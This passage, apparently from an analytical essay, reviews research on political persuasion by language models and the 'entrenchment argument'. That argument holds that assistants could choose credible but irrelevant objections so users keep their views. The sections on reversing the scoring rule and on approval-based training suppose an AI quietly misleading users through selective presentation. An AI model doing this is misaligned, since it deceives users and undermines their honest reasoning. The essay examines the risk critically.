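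Velez and Liu needed experiment 5 because they had changed the tone and the measures at the same time. The civil paragraph did not significantly raise scores on either new measure, and it lowered willingness to defend the position. This suggests that the earlier failure to find hardening was not due only to ceiling effects.

The results only partly support the usual summary, that civil objections moderate people's views and vitriolic ones harden them. Vitriol raised both measures in experiment 4 but only extremity in experiment 5. The civil version also raised extremity slightly, and with standard errors of 0.07, chance could explain the difference between 0.09 and 0.20. Tone had a clearer effect on willingness to defend, but on that measure vitriol only removed the softening that the civil version produced. The new measures also differ slightly from confidence, since an insulted participant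 may be more willing to defend a position without thinking it any more likely to be true.

Still, the results for civil arguments are probably more relevant to AI assistants, which rarely insult people who ask for the other side. A polite assistant that reports the accusation "Meat is murder" as something activists say is milder than the vitriolic paragraphs were, but none of these experiments tested that case.

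More recent work with chatbots also found no sign that ordinary disagreement backfires. For *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue with an AI about issues such as voting by mail, while another 58 wrote essays. Some people in each group defended their own view. Those who did so while the AI presented the opposing view moved toward the other side by 0.43 standard deviations more than those who did so in an essay, though this figure is imprecise because so few people wrote essays. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that an adversarial debate would backfire for people defending their own view, compared with a collaborative discussion, but they found no significant difference between the two.

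### When harder scrutiny is reasonable

Taber and Lodge are not sure that people ought to examine all arguments equally, though the word "bias" suggests this. They say "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article. A person's attitude may come from a lot of earlier thought, and new arguments about politics often come from opponents with something to gain. It can then be sensible to trust the attitude more than the argument, or at least to check the argument carefully before accepting it.

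The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) defends selective scrutiny because it can give a person more evidence. Suppose the meat-eater spends ten minutes on the infants objection and one minute on an argument for eating meat, and finds a real gap in the infants objection. The meat-eater now knows something that a quicker reader does not. It would be odd to require them to ignore the gap just because the search was one-sided. Other work allows that hardening can itself be rational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show that two people who both follow Bayes' rule can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if their background assumptions differ. Dorst (2023) argues that even predictable polarization can be rational, partly because a person who finds a flaw knows what they have found, while a person who finds none can't be sure that none exists.

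Taber and Lodge also sympathize with the opposing case, that rational updating requires people to assess new evidence separately from what they already believe, because someone who bends all evidence to fit a belief can't learn from the world. Some of Edwards and Smith's results look more like bending evidence than checking it. They asked students only whether a conclusion followed from its premise, and a student's view of the death penalty should have little bearing on that. The students' longer search may have turned up real gaps in the opposing arguments, but the same students would presumably have found gaps in the friendly arguments if they had looked, since they rated the two sets about equally strong on average.

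The defense of selective scrutiny gets weaker when an assistant picks the arguments. Imagine that there are ten well-known objections to eating meat, and that a careful reader would find a serious flaw in three of them and none in the other seven. (The numbers are invented.) If the user reads three objections drawn at random, the chance that all three are flawed is

(3/10) × (2/9) × (1/8) = 1/120.

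Suppose there are ten objections to eating meat, and three of them are flawed. If an assistant picked three at random and a user found flaws in all of them, the user would have good reason to suspect that most of the ten are flawed. If the assistant deliberately selects the three flawed ones, the user will find flaws in all three every time. The user would be right to reject those three objections, but wrong to conclude anything from them about the seven that the assistant left out.

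Kelly's point holds for any objection the user has examined. It extends to the whole case against the user's view only if the user allows for how the assistant chose the objections, which even Chandra and colleagues' simulated rational users did only partly. Careful scrutiny does not protect the user here and may make matters worse, because a careful reader will find the flaw in a weak objection and may then feel entitled to more confidence than before, while a careless reader might miss the flaw and become a little less confident.

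The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) found that people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original attitude when they believed the message was strong, but not when they believed it was weak. They seemed to reason that an attitude that survives a strong attack must be a good one. If an assistant introduced the slogan as "the strongest argument against your view", users who believed this and resisted the slogan could become more certain in the same way. Velez and Liu's first two experiments are a weak test of this, because nobody told participants that the arguments were strong and most participants had no room to become more certain.

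### Which form of entrenchment the evidence supports

Large studies have rarely found that opposing arguments harden people's views. Velez and Liu found hardening only when the arguments were vitriolic, even though they chose people's most deeply held positions and encouraged some of them to reason in a partisan way. Anyone claiming that tailored objections routinely make users more extreme would need to identify something these studies lacked. The obvious candidate is a false belief that the assistant has presented the best of the other side.

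It is harder to tell from the evidence whether tailored objections hold users in place. Disconfirmation bias makes people change their views less than they would if they read every argument in the same way, but this bias comes from the users themselves and would affect how they read a fair set of objections too. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to compare a fair set with objections chosen because participants could easily dismiss them.

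The studies in this section did not deliberately use weak objections. Edwards and Smith wrote arguments to be moderately strong. Taber and Lodge took theirs from organizations trying to win the debate, and checked that the two sides were about equally strong. Human raters judged GPT-3's objections to be as persuasive as those written by people, though some of its short ones look easy to dismiss. For example, a participant who wanted Congress to deal with healthcare costs read that no single solution fits every case and that some solutions might be unpopular with voters. Velez and Liu argue that if the objections were weak, hardening should have been easier to find, because earlier researchers had shown that weak objections provoke more refutations than strong ones. This is some evidence that weak objections do not harden people's views, although ceiling effects could have hidden some hardening.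 It does not show that weak objections change people's minds as much as strong ones would.

In the third experiment, a single civil paragraph from GPT-3 lowered the strength of people's most important political position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The most politically knowledgeable participants shifted the most, contrary to what Taber and Lodge would have predicted. If GPT-3 had instead picked an objection that each participant could dismiss at once, it might have produced no change. A user whose assistant chooses objections this way could miss a similar shift.

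## Whether it matters which objection is shown

The entrenchment argument depends on the assumption that users who see different objections end up with different beliefs. In the most direct test of this, people received arguments against different beliefs underlying the same kind of strongly held view.

### Focal and distal beliefs

Researchers who study fact-checking have long been puzzled that people so often accept a correction but keep the opinion it was supposed to change. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists Patrick Liu, Yamil Velez and Scott Clifford propose that many corrections address beliefs that do little to support the opinion, so people can give up those beliefs without changing their minds about the larger issue. They call the extent to which a belief bears on an attitude its "belief relevance".

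To test this, the researchers had participants talk with a language model about an issue on which they held a strong view. The model drew out the view and a focal belief, which the person described as central to it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group received a factual argument, written by the model, against the focal belief. Another received an argument against a distal belief, which was relevant to the view but had not been mentioned by the person. The third received a placebo. They ran the experiment on two large online samples, neither recruited to represent the whole population.

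Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted, and those beliefs were still weaker a week later. But the arguments against focal beliefs changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. According to Liu's list of publications, the *American Political Science Review* has since accepted the study as *Beyond Belief Change*. That version's abstract reports effects on beliefs after ten days.

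An argument can weaken a belief without much changing the person's overall attitude. As an illustration, suppose an argument lowers someone's confidence in a belief by *d* points, and that belief has weight *w* in their attitude. The attitude then moves by roughly *w* × *d*. If two arguments each lower a belief by 20 points, but the first belief has a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.1, the first argument moves the attitude by 10 points and the second by 2. A researcher who measured only the beliefs would think the two arguments had worked equally well.

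The meat-eater's focal belief is that animals lack complex thought. A factual argument against it might present evidence that pigs can plan ahead. The infants objection is aimed at the same reason, but on the grounds that the belief, even if true, doesn't settle the question. The effect of meat on the climate is distal for this user. If they accept the assistant's climate figures, they have changed their mind about that effect, but they may be only a point or two less confident that eating meat is permissible.

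This makes the climate objection harder to recognize as soft than the slogan. A user who dismisses "Meat is murder" in five seconds might wonder whether the assistant was trying, while one who concedes a point about the climate has some reason to feel open-minded. A developer who checked whether the objections were accurate and whether users accepted them would also find nothing wrong.

The experiments show that distal arguments changed attitudes less than focal ones did, but not that they had no effect. Some people who never mention the climate would care about it a good deal once they saw the figures. However, the researchers deliberately chose distal beliefs relevant to the attitude, so an assistant selecting for irrelevance could presumably find objections that moved people even less.

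People may also not know why they hold their views. A person who is asked for a reason may make one up on the spot to justify a view that came from family, friends or habit. But arguments against stated reasons did better than arguments against beliefs the person hadn't mentioned, which suggests that stated reasons are at least somewhat informative. Another explanation is that people pay more attention to an argument that responds to what they have just said. Either way, an assistant can protect a user's view by choosing objections that avoid the reason the user gave.

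The idea of choosing arguments by their connection to the outcome predates language models. *Predictive Validity of an Empirical Approach for Selecting Promising Message Topics* (Lee, Brennan and colleagues, 2016) describes several methods for planning campaigns that recommend messages about the beliefs most strongly associated with people's intentions. Those methods look for beliefs that matter across a population, while a language model can ask each person. Still, the older approach shows that an assistant could favor soft objections without notes on a particular user, by learning which beliefs generally have little to do with a view and concentrating on those.

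### When one objection is not enough

Even an objection aimed directly at a belief can fail if the person's other beliefs explain it away. Neuroscience News' *The Key to Debunking False Beliefs Is by Addressing Underlying Belief Systems* describes a survey of 1,642 Americans during the vote count in the 2020 presidential election. Participants considered hypothetical results and said how much fraud they would then believe had occurred. Their belief in fraud rose if their preferred candidate lost and fell if he won, and both changes were larger among stronger partisans.

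This looks like motivated reasoning, but the researchers found that a model of rational updating fit the answers better. The model included three connected beliefs: who had really won more votes, how common fraud was, and which side it helped. An invented example shows why these connections matter. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that their candidate won more votes, and thinks there is a 10% chance of fraud large enough to make that candidate lose regardless. The candidate would then be declared the loser if there was such fraud (10%) or if there was no fraud and the candidate really got fewer votes (9%). After hearing of a loss, the voter should put the chance of fraud at

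0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09) ≈ 53%.

A voter who began with the same 10% suspicion of fraud but thought the race was even should raise it to only about 18%. Both voters are reasoning correctly, without wishful thinking. The researchers suggest that changing such beliefs may require addressing several key beliefs at once.

The same could happen with evidence about pigs. A user who already believes that most animal researchers are activists can attribute the evidence to their politics. An assistant that wanted the user to reconsider should therefore use its three or four objections together. It might give the evidence about pigs, explain why the research is trustworthy, and add the infants objection in case the user still thinks complex thought is what counts. An answer with one objection about the climate, one about the user's health and one about working conditions in slaughterhouses would cover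 more topics and might look more balanced, but it would barely challenge the user's own reason.

An objection can also address the right subject but fail because of its tone, as the vitriolic paragraphs did in Velez and Liu's experiments.

### Answering a believer's own evidence

In the focal and distal experiments, people read an argument that a model had written for them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model argue with people over three rounds of conversation. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each of them to describe it, give the evidence they found convincing, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to talk them out of it, and could respond to both their evidence and their replies. Participants in the comparison groups instead talked with the model about something unrelated.

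The average fall was about a fifth, so someone who started at 80 would have ended at around 64, and the effect was just as large two months later. This is much bigger and more lasting than the five points Coppock gives for something like an opinion article, though the two figures come from very different kinds of belief.

The experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed to this result, because the comparison groups got no rebuttal of the conspiracy theory, not even a generic one. It shows only that a long, well-informed and personal argument works better than a conversation about another subject. A conversation also lets a model recover from a poor choice of objection. If it answers the wrong piece of evidence, the believer can say so, and the model has two more rounds to find the right one. The assistant has no such chance if a user asks for a list of objections and then closes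 the window.

Later studies have ruled out some other explanations. One was that people deferred to the model because they thought a machine would be neutral, in which case the choice of argument would matter less. Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, nearly 1,000 people took part. Their confidence in conspiracy theories and other inaccurate beliefs fell whichever they were told. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports this as a sign that the quality of the arguments is what persuades people.

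The method also seems to work on beliefs that involve prejudice. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, reports an experiment with 1,224 adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Participants described their belief and their evidence for it, as in the original study. Some then had a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, others talked with it about working from home, and a third group read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversations reduced participants' belief.

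These studies make it more plausible that people were responding to what the model said, rather than just to who said it. But they don't compare an argument against the person's reason with an equally serious argument against something else, as the focal and distal experiments do. The conversations show that people can change their minds a good deal when a model engages with their evidence, and the focal and distal experiments show that an argument's effectiveness depends partly on what it targets.

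### Choosing an argument from a model of the listener

Users can't normally see how a language model chose one objection over another. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, 2021) built a persuasion system in which every step of the choice is explicit. It doesn't need a language model because it selects from a fixed set of written arguments, each a sentence or two long.

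The system stores these in an argument graph. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means the first is an objection to the second. Suppose the system is meant to persuade the meat-eater that eating meat is wrong. "Animals lack complex thought" has an arrow pointing to that claim, and the infants objection has an arrow pointing to "Animals lack complex thought". The infants objection therefore defends the original claim by countering an objection to it.

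Since the 1990s, computer scientists have used graphs like this to work out which arguments can be defended against every attack. Hadoux and colleagues decided against this approach because earlier studies had found that such methods can be poor at predicting what people accept, and a persuasion system has to predict how a particular person will react, reasonably or not.

The system's user model has two parts, one of which is a set of beliefs. For each argument, the system estimates how strongly the user believes it on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as belief. Because this estimate is uncertain, the system stores a curve showing how likely each value is, based on ratings from other people. Sometimes a single curve doesn't describe the ratings well. In the study, this happened with the argument that everyone should contribute to the cost of university education because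 it benefits the whole economy. The best description combined two groups. One, with 85% of the weight, was spread around the middle of the scale. The other, with 15%, was bunched at the extremes, mostly near complete disbelief. The average across both is about 0.46, which would be a very poor guess for most people in the smaller group.

Hadoux and colleagues suggest using existing information, such as a medical record, to work out which group a new user belongs to. A system could then predict which arguments the user is likely to reject before the user has said anything about them.

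The other part of the user model ranks the user's concerns, the things that matter to them. Hadoux and colleagues give the example of a hospital fundraiser who stops a passerby near a university. The passerby is probably a professor, and would believe equally that a donation pays for cancer research and that it pays for hearing equipment. But a professor is likely to care more about research, so the fundraiser should mention that.

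More recent evidence suggests that addressing a person's concerns can make a large difference. In *Issue-Based Microtargeting*, a working paper that Liu wrote with Velez, people heard audio campaign advertisements written by a language model. Advertisements about issues the person had named as important raised support for a candidate by over 10 percentage points more than a generic advertisement known to perform well. Advertisements based on demographics or personality had mixed results. The election was hypothetical, and choosing a candidate is different from giving up a belief, but a campaign choosing among many issues is in much the same position as an assistant choosing among many objections.

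Hadoux and colleagues' own experiments were about university tuition fees. In one version, the system opens by claiming that universities should continue to charge students £9,000. The user then picks reasons for disagreeing from a menu, for example that fees are unfair or that they leave students in debt. The user can also agree, or disagree for a reason that isn't listed. The system's next message has to answer every reason the user picked. In later messages, the system may leave some of the user's arguments unanswered, because a complete reply can be exhausting to read.

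To decide what to say, the system uses Monte Carlo Tree Search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system considers the messages it could send next.
2. For each one, it simulates many ways the conversation could continue, guessing from the user model which replies the user would choose.
3. It estimates what the user would believe at the end of each simulated conversation.
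4. It gives each conversation a score that combines those beliefs with how well the arguments matched the user's concerns.
5. It sends the message that leads to the best scores, and repeats the process after the user replies.

In a trial with human participants, this system was more persuasive than a baseline that ignored beliefs and concerns. This supports the idea that a model of the listener helps in choosing arguments. We can't tell from the trial whether beliefs or concerns were more useful, since the baseline ignored both.

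### The same rule with the opposite goal

In a system like this, the goal enters only through the score. If a developer rewarded the system for leaving the user's opinion where it was, the graph, the user model and the search could all stay the same. Suppose such a system made these predictions about the meat-eater, who starts out 80% confident that eating meat is permissible. (The numbers are invented.)

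| Objection | How credible the user would find it, from 0 to 1 | Confidence that eating meat is permissible afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 0.70 | 65% |
| Climate | 0.80 | 78% |
| "Meat is murder" | 0.05 | 80% |

A system trying to change the user's mind will choose the infants objection, because it leads to the lowest confidence, while one trying to protect the user's opinion will choose the slogan.

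But a user who asked for a serious case against eating meat might be annoyed to get a slogan. Suppose the system also cares whether the user finds the objection credible, and scores each one as

confidence afterward + *k* × credibility,

where confidence is written as a fraction and *k* is the importance of credibility. The slogan scores 0.80 + 0.05*k* and the climate objection scores 0.78 + 0.80*k*. The climate objection wins as soon as *k* is greater than about 0.03. It gives up only two points of protection and is far more credible. The infants objection can't win at any positive value of *k*, because it scores worse than the climate objection on both counts.

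These particular numbers guarantee that result, but the pattern is likely to be common. Many serious objections to a view will have little to do with a given person's reasons for holding it. If assistants favor their users' comfort, we should expect them to offer respectable objections that don't address the user's reasons more often than they offer obviously bad ones. Training on users' approval could produce this behavior if users approve of answers that are credible and undemanding.

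Hadoux and colleagues' rules for conversation would prevent some of this. If the user picks "animals lack complex thought" from the menu, the system's next message has to include an objection to that reason, and the climate objection doesn't address it. The system could still choose a weak objection to the right reason, such as "many pet owners think their dogs are clever". The rule also wouldn't help a user who asked for the other side without giving a reason. An ordinary assistant isn't bound by a rule like this.

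The reversal is an inference from how the rule works. In all the experiments described here, the researchers or their systems chose arguments to change people's minds. The distal arguments come closest to soft objections, but even they were meant to weaken a belief, and they did. A direct test would need to compare objections chosen to be dismissed with both objections to the participant's focal belief and objections chosen without information about the participant.

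That last comparison might show less harm than the entrenchment argument suggests. Suppose there are ten objections to a view, one of which would lower a particular user's confidence by 15 points, while each of the others would lower it by 2. An assistant without information about the user that picks an objection at random will lower the user's confidence by 3.3 points on average. An assistant that avoids the most effective objection will lower it by 2. Avoiding that objection therefore reduces the effect on the user's confidence by only 1.3 points compared with a random choice, but by 13 points compared with using the same information to choose the most effective objection.

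## How much knowing the person adds to an AI's persuasiveness

In the example of the ten objections, information about the user was valuable because one objection would work far better on that user than the other nine. Real arguments may not differ that much. Researchers have tested this indirectly by giving a language model facts about a person, telling it to persuade that person, and comparing the result with how well a model does without the facts. Most reported gains are small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Skeptics about tailoring rely on these results, so it matters what each model knew and what the researchers compared it with.

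### Facts about the reader

Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 experiment, which supports the skeptical view, had 8,587 participants. For people in the tailored group, a web application inserted their answers to demographic and political questions into GPT-4's instructions on the spot, so each person read messages written for them alone. Other people read messages that GPT-4 had written without those answers. The untailored messages moved people by 6.20 percentage points on average, and the tailored ones by 4.83. This difference may be due to chance. If tailoring had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 23% of the time (P = 0.226). Giving GPT-4 more facts about each person, or different ones, did not change the pattern.

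By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT matched to readers' psychological profiles had significantly more influence than non-personalized ones. But their 1,788 participants were spread over seven sub-studies, an average of about 255 each. Samples this small give imprecise estimates, and the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too high.

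*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways. The researchers expected a generic message to persuade least, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs to do better, a six-turn argument to do better still, and a six-turn "motivational interview" to persuade most. In motivational interviewing, a technique from therapy, the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the researchers found no evidence that the tailored message or the conversations did better than the generic message.

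Their experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, and two points is a lot when the whole effect is three or four. If a generic message moved people by 3 points and a tailored one by 4.5, the tailored message would be 50% more effective, but the researchers might easily have missed the difference.

Argyle and colleagues also checked that the four kinds of message made similar arguments but presented them differently. This was a sensible way to compare methods of persuasion without also varying the quality of the arguments. But it means their result is better evidence about tailoring the style of an argument than about choosing a different argument for each person.

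### The figure of 81%

The best-known figure supporting tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each arguing a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information". Neither GPT-4 nor the human opponents learned why participants held their views.

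The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher with personalized GPT-4 than with a human who had no personal information. That comparison changes two things at once, since it replaces the human with GPT-4 and also supplies the six facts. GPT-4 without the facts already had odds 21.9% higher than the same human opponents, although that difference was not statistically significant. To isolate what the facts added, we can divide one ratio by the other:

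1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487.

Personalized GPT-4 therefore had odds about 49% higher than unpersonalized GPT-4. The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they made a calculation error and correct the figure to P = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an advantage.

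The experiment can't rule out an advantage from personalization either. Salvi and colleagues convert the 81.2% to show that personalized GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. The same conversion turns the 49% into about 60%, which would be a substantial benefit from six demographic facts if it were real. With only 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, the experiment was too small to tell.

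Other researchers have nevertheless treated the 81.2% as the effect of personalization. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues used it to decide how many participants they needed for *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). They had 835 people read texts on ten political issues, but they personalized every model-written text, so their results cannot show what personalization adds. The personalized texts from GPT-4 were no more persuasive than a neutral text.

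### Giving the model the person's reasons

Age and party are poor guides to why someone holds a view. A single message also gives the model no chance to find out more. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a 2025 paper, suggested that personalization might help more in a conversation of several turns.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas on a much larger scale. In their three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. When a model tried to persuade someone, the conversation averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers personalized these conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the person's initial attitude score and written explanation of that attitude to the model's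 instructions. They also trained models further on conversations labeled with the same information and nine demographic and political facts about the person. Finally, they used all this information to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several replies will be most persuasive, so that the system could send that reply.

On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the experiments added more than one point. Because the sample was large, this is good evidence that the gain was real but small.

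Other changes increased persuasion more than personalization did. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Using a reward model to choose among at least 12 possible replies added 2.32 points for the open models the researchers tested. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points even though they were probably the same size and differed only in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. A conversation with only the basic instruction moved people by 8.34 points, and personalization added roughly a twentieth of that.

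These models had people's stated reasons, so the result can't be explained by their having only demographics. But the models in the comparison group could read what people wrote during the conversation, and someone who explained their reason in the first message gave the model most of the information it needed. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of having the information in advance. The full effect of knowing someone's reasons could be larger.

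An experiment during Poland's 2025 presidential election came closer to measuring that. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had people talk with an AI that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. They then measured each person's preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap between the two groups' preferences, adjusted for where people started, shows how persuasive the AI was. The researchers also varied what they told it:

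| Version of the AI | What it knew and how it was to argue | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Person's leanings, chosen issue and written reasons; respectful, factual arguments | 9.9 points |
| Non-specific | Same information; no advice on how to argue | 8.1 points |
| Non-personalized | No information in advance; generic arguments, with no response to the person's concerns | 8.4 points |
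| No facts | Same information as the baseline; no facts or reasoned arguments | 2.2 points |

The non-personalized AI had to acknowledge each message briefly and then return to its own arguments. Even so, its effect was only 1.6 points smaller than the personalized AI's 9.9 points. The confidence interval runs from about 6 points smaller to about 3 points larger, so the results are compatible with no benefit from personalization, but also with a benefit that accounts for more than half of the AI's effect.

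The result for turnout was different. When the baseline AI argued for Trzaskowski, his supporters became more likely to say they would vote, and this effect disappeared in the non-personalized version. Lin and colleagues found no similar change for Nawrocki's supporters, but the baseline AI had not made them more likely to say they would vote either. I would not put much weight on the turnout result, because the researchers tested many combinations of outcome and instruction.

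### Why the results differ

Meta-analysis has not yet resolved the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only the study by Salvi and colleagues included a personalized model, so the meta-analysis gives no average effect for personalization.

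Differences in what the model knows about the person explain only some of the disagreement between studies. Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political facts and found no benefit, while Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles and found one. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did not find the large benefit we would expect if knowing a person's stated reasons were crucial.

The choice of comparison probably explains more. In the experiments on focal beliefs and on campaign advertisements about issues people had named, the tailored message addressed something that the alternative could miss. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their personalized models with models that could use any argument and respond to objections. Such a model has many chances to address a person's reason without knowing it beforehand. Targeting that reason may therefore be only slightly better than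 arguing broadly, even though missing it altogether would be much worse.

The length of a response also affects how much knowing the user helps. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. A model that makes that many claims about eating meat will probably cover animal minds, the climate and human health even if it knows nothing about the user, while a model limited to two sentences has to choose among them. An assistant that lists three or four objections is somewhere in between, so knowing the user could help it more than it would help the models in those long conversations.

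Evidence is mixed on whether conversations persuade because the model adapts to each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for their six-turn conversations, and the inattentive AI in Poland was nearly as persuasive as the attentive one. Conversations may work partly because they contain more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

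Models may also learn to use kinds of knowledge that these experiments did not cover. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rate and pupil size while it argued against their opinions in virtual reality. People moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the readings. However, the study had only 24 participants, and in that condition the chatbot was also told to infer their mood and adapt its tone. People became more committed to their own view in six conversations with the readings and six without them, so the study gave no sign that adapting to a person makes this more likely.

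### A small gain does not mean a small loss

In all these experiments, the model had instructions to change people's minds. The skeptical argument needs an extra assumption to extend their results to an assistant that might do the reverse and choose objections that leave the user's mind unchanged. Whether assistants do this without instructions is a separate question.

Suppose a generic answer moves a user by *g*, the best answer for that user would move them by *b*, and the softest answer they would still accept as a serious reply would move them by *s*. Compared with the generic answer, tailoring to persuade can gain at most *b* − *g*, while tailoring to leave the user unmoved can lose as much as *g* − *s*. The possible gain doesn't depend on *s*, so the possible loss can be large even when the gain is small.

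Hackenburg and colleagues found that a basic conversation moved people by 8.34 points and that personalization added 0.43. If a model instead said something that had no effect, all 8.34 points would be lost, about 19 times what personalization added. This is an upper limit, assuming the useless answer doesn't backfire, and a real assistant might come nowhere near it. But the small gain from personalization is no reason to think that the loss would be small.

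Whether it would be small depends on why tailoring added so little. Suppose that a generic answer lowers the meat-eater's confidence by 10 points, and an answer written for that user lowers it by 10.5. (The numbers are invented.)

One possible explanation is that the generic answer was already close to the best available. It included the infants objection because it is well known, so knowing the user's reason could only improve the wording. If so, an assistant that left out the infants objection could lose most of the 10 points.

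Alternatively, all serious objections might work about equally well. The climate objection might lower the user's confidence by 9 points, so giving it instead of the generic answer would make only a one-point difference. The skeptical argument depends on this assumption, but Coppock's finding is about differences between people, so it doesn't establish it.

Models may also have had useful information and used it badly. An ideal answer might have lowered the user's confidence by 20 points, but the model failed to find it. This would give the skeptics some reassurance for now, since a model that can't find the best objection for a person may also have trouble finding the softest one. A better model could find both.

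The evidence suggests that some serious arguments work better than others. The experiments on focal and distal beliefs found clear differences between arguments even when both were relevant to the person's view. In Poland, removing personalization reduced the AI's effect by 1.6 points, while forbidding facts and reasoned argument reduced it by 7.7 points, nearly four-fifths of the total. A similar ban in Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment reduced the gap between the groups from 10.0 points to 4.2. In both countries, the AI without facts still had information about the person and still tried to persuade them, but its polite, fluent messages had little substance.

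But a soft objection can be full of facts. The Polish and Canadian results show that a message can be much less persuasive than an ordinary persuasive one, but they don't show how much less persuasive a factual but irrelevant message would be.

### Messages written for the wrong person

A donation study comes closer, because it included messages that fit their readers badly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans short social media posts asking for money for cancer charities. GPT-4.5 or a person wrote each post, either for a general audience or for a particular combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants saw some posts that matched their own profile, some generic ones, and some written for roughly the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal meant for a young, secular,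 left-leaning woman.

In the second experiment, people rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts on a seven-point scale. Posts matched to the reader averaged 4.93, almost the same as generic posts (4.94), while posts written for the wrong person averaged about 0.4 points lower, at 4.55. Ratings in the first experiment, which had 658 participants, followed the same pattern.

Donations were less consistent than ratings. Each participant could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment, mismatched appeals reduced donations, and matched appeals brought no significant benefit over a generic post. In the second, with 642 participants, people gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus after a matched post, 11.1% after a generic one, and 11.0% after a mismatched one, so matching increased donations and mismatching did not measurably reduce them. The asymmetry appeared in the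 ratings from both experiments but only in the donations from the first.

The study is also an imperfect test of soft objections. GPT-4.5 wrote the mismatched posts to persuade other people, and they failed with these readers by accident. A post plainly addressed to another kind of person might put readers off in a way that the climate objection wouldn't. But a system that deliberately chose posts that would fail could probably find less persuasive ones.

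A system like that would need the user model only for finding weak objections that seem serious to the user. An assistant that gives everyone weak objections harms the user just as much, but the user model doesn't cause that harm.

### Whether other sources would make up the loss

Skeptics also reply that people hear objections from friends, newspapers and teachers as well as from an assistant. If the assistant leaves out the infants objection, the meat-eater might still read it in an article. Most of what the assistant withheld, they argue, would reach the user anyway.

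This effect depends on how many of the opposing arguments reach the user through the assistant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user would normally come across 20 equally good objections to eating meat in a year. If two of those would have come from the assistant and it gives useless ones instead, the user loses a tenth of the year's push toward reconsidering, compared with three-quarters if the assistant replaces 15.

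The loss from a single soft answer also shrinks as the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. At that rate, the user's loss from a soft answer would fall by more than half within a month. The benefit of a single good answer would shrink for the same reason.

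I find this reply convincing for famous objections and casual users, but less so for people who turn to an assistant because they rarely hear the other side elsewhere. The most knowledgeable students in Taber and Lodge's study mostly chose to read arguments from their own side, and people like them may get few serious objections except when they ask for them. The reply also depends on the other sources being independent of the assistant. If the user finds or summarizes articles with the same assistant, it could leave out the infants objection on Thursday too. And a user who concludes on Monday that the other side has nothing better than the climate objection may not read the article at all.

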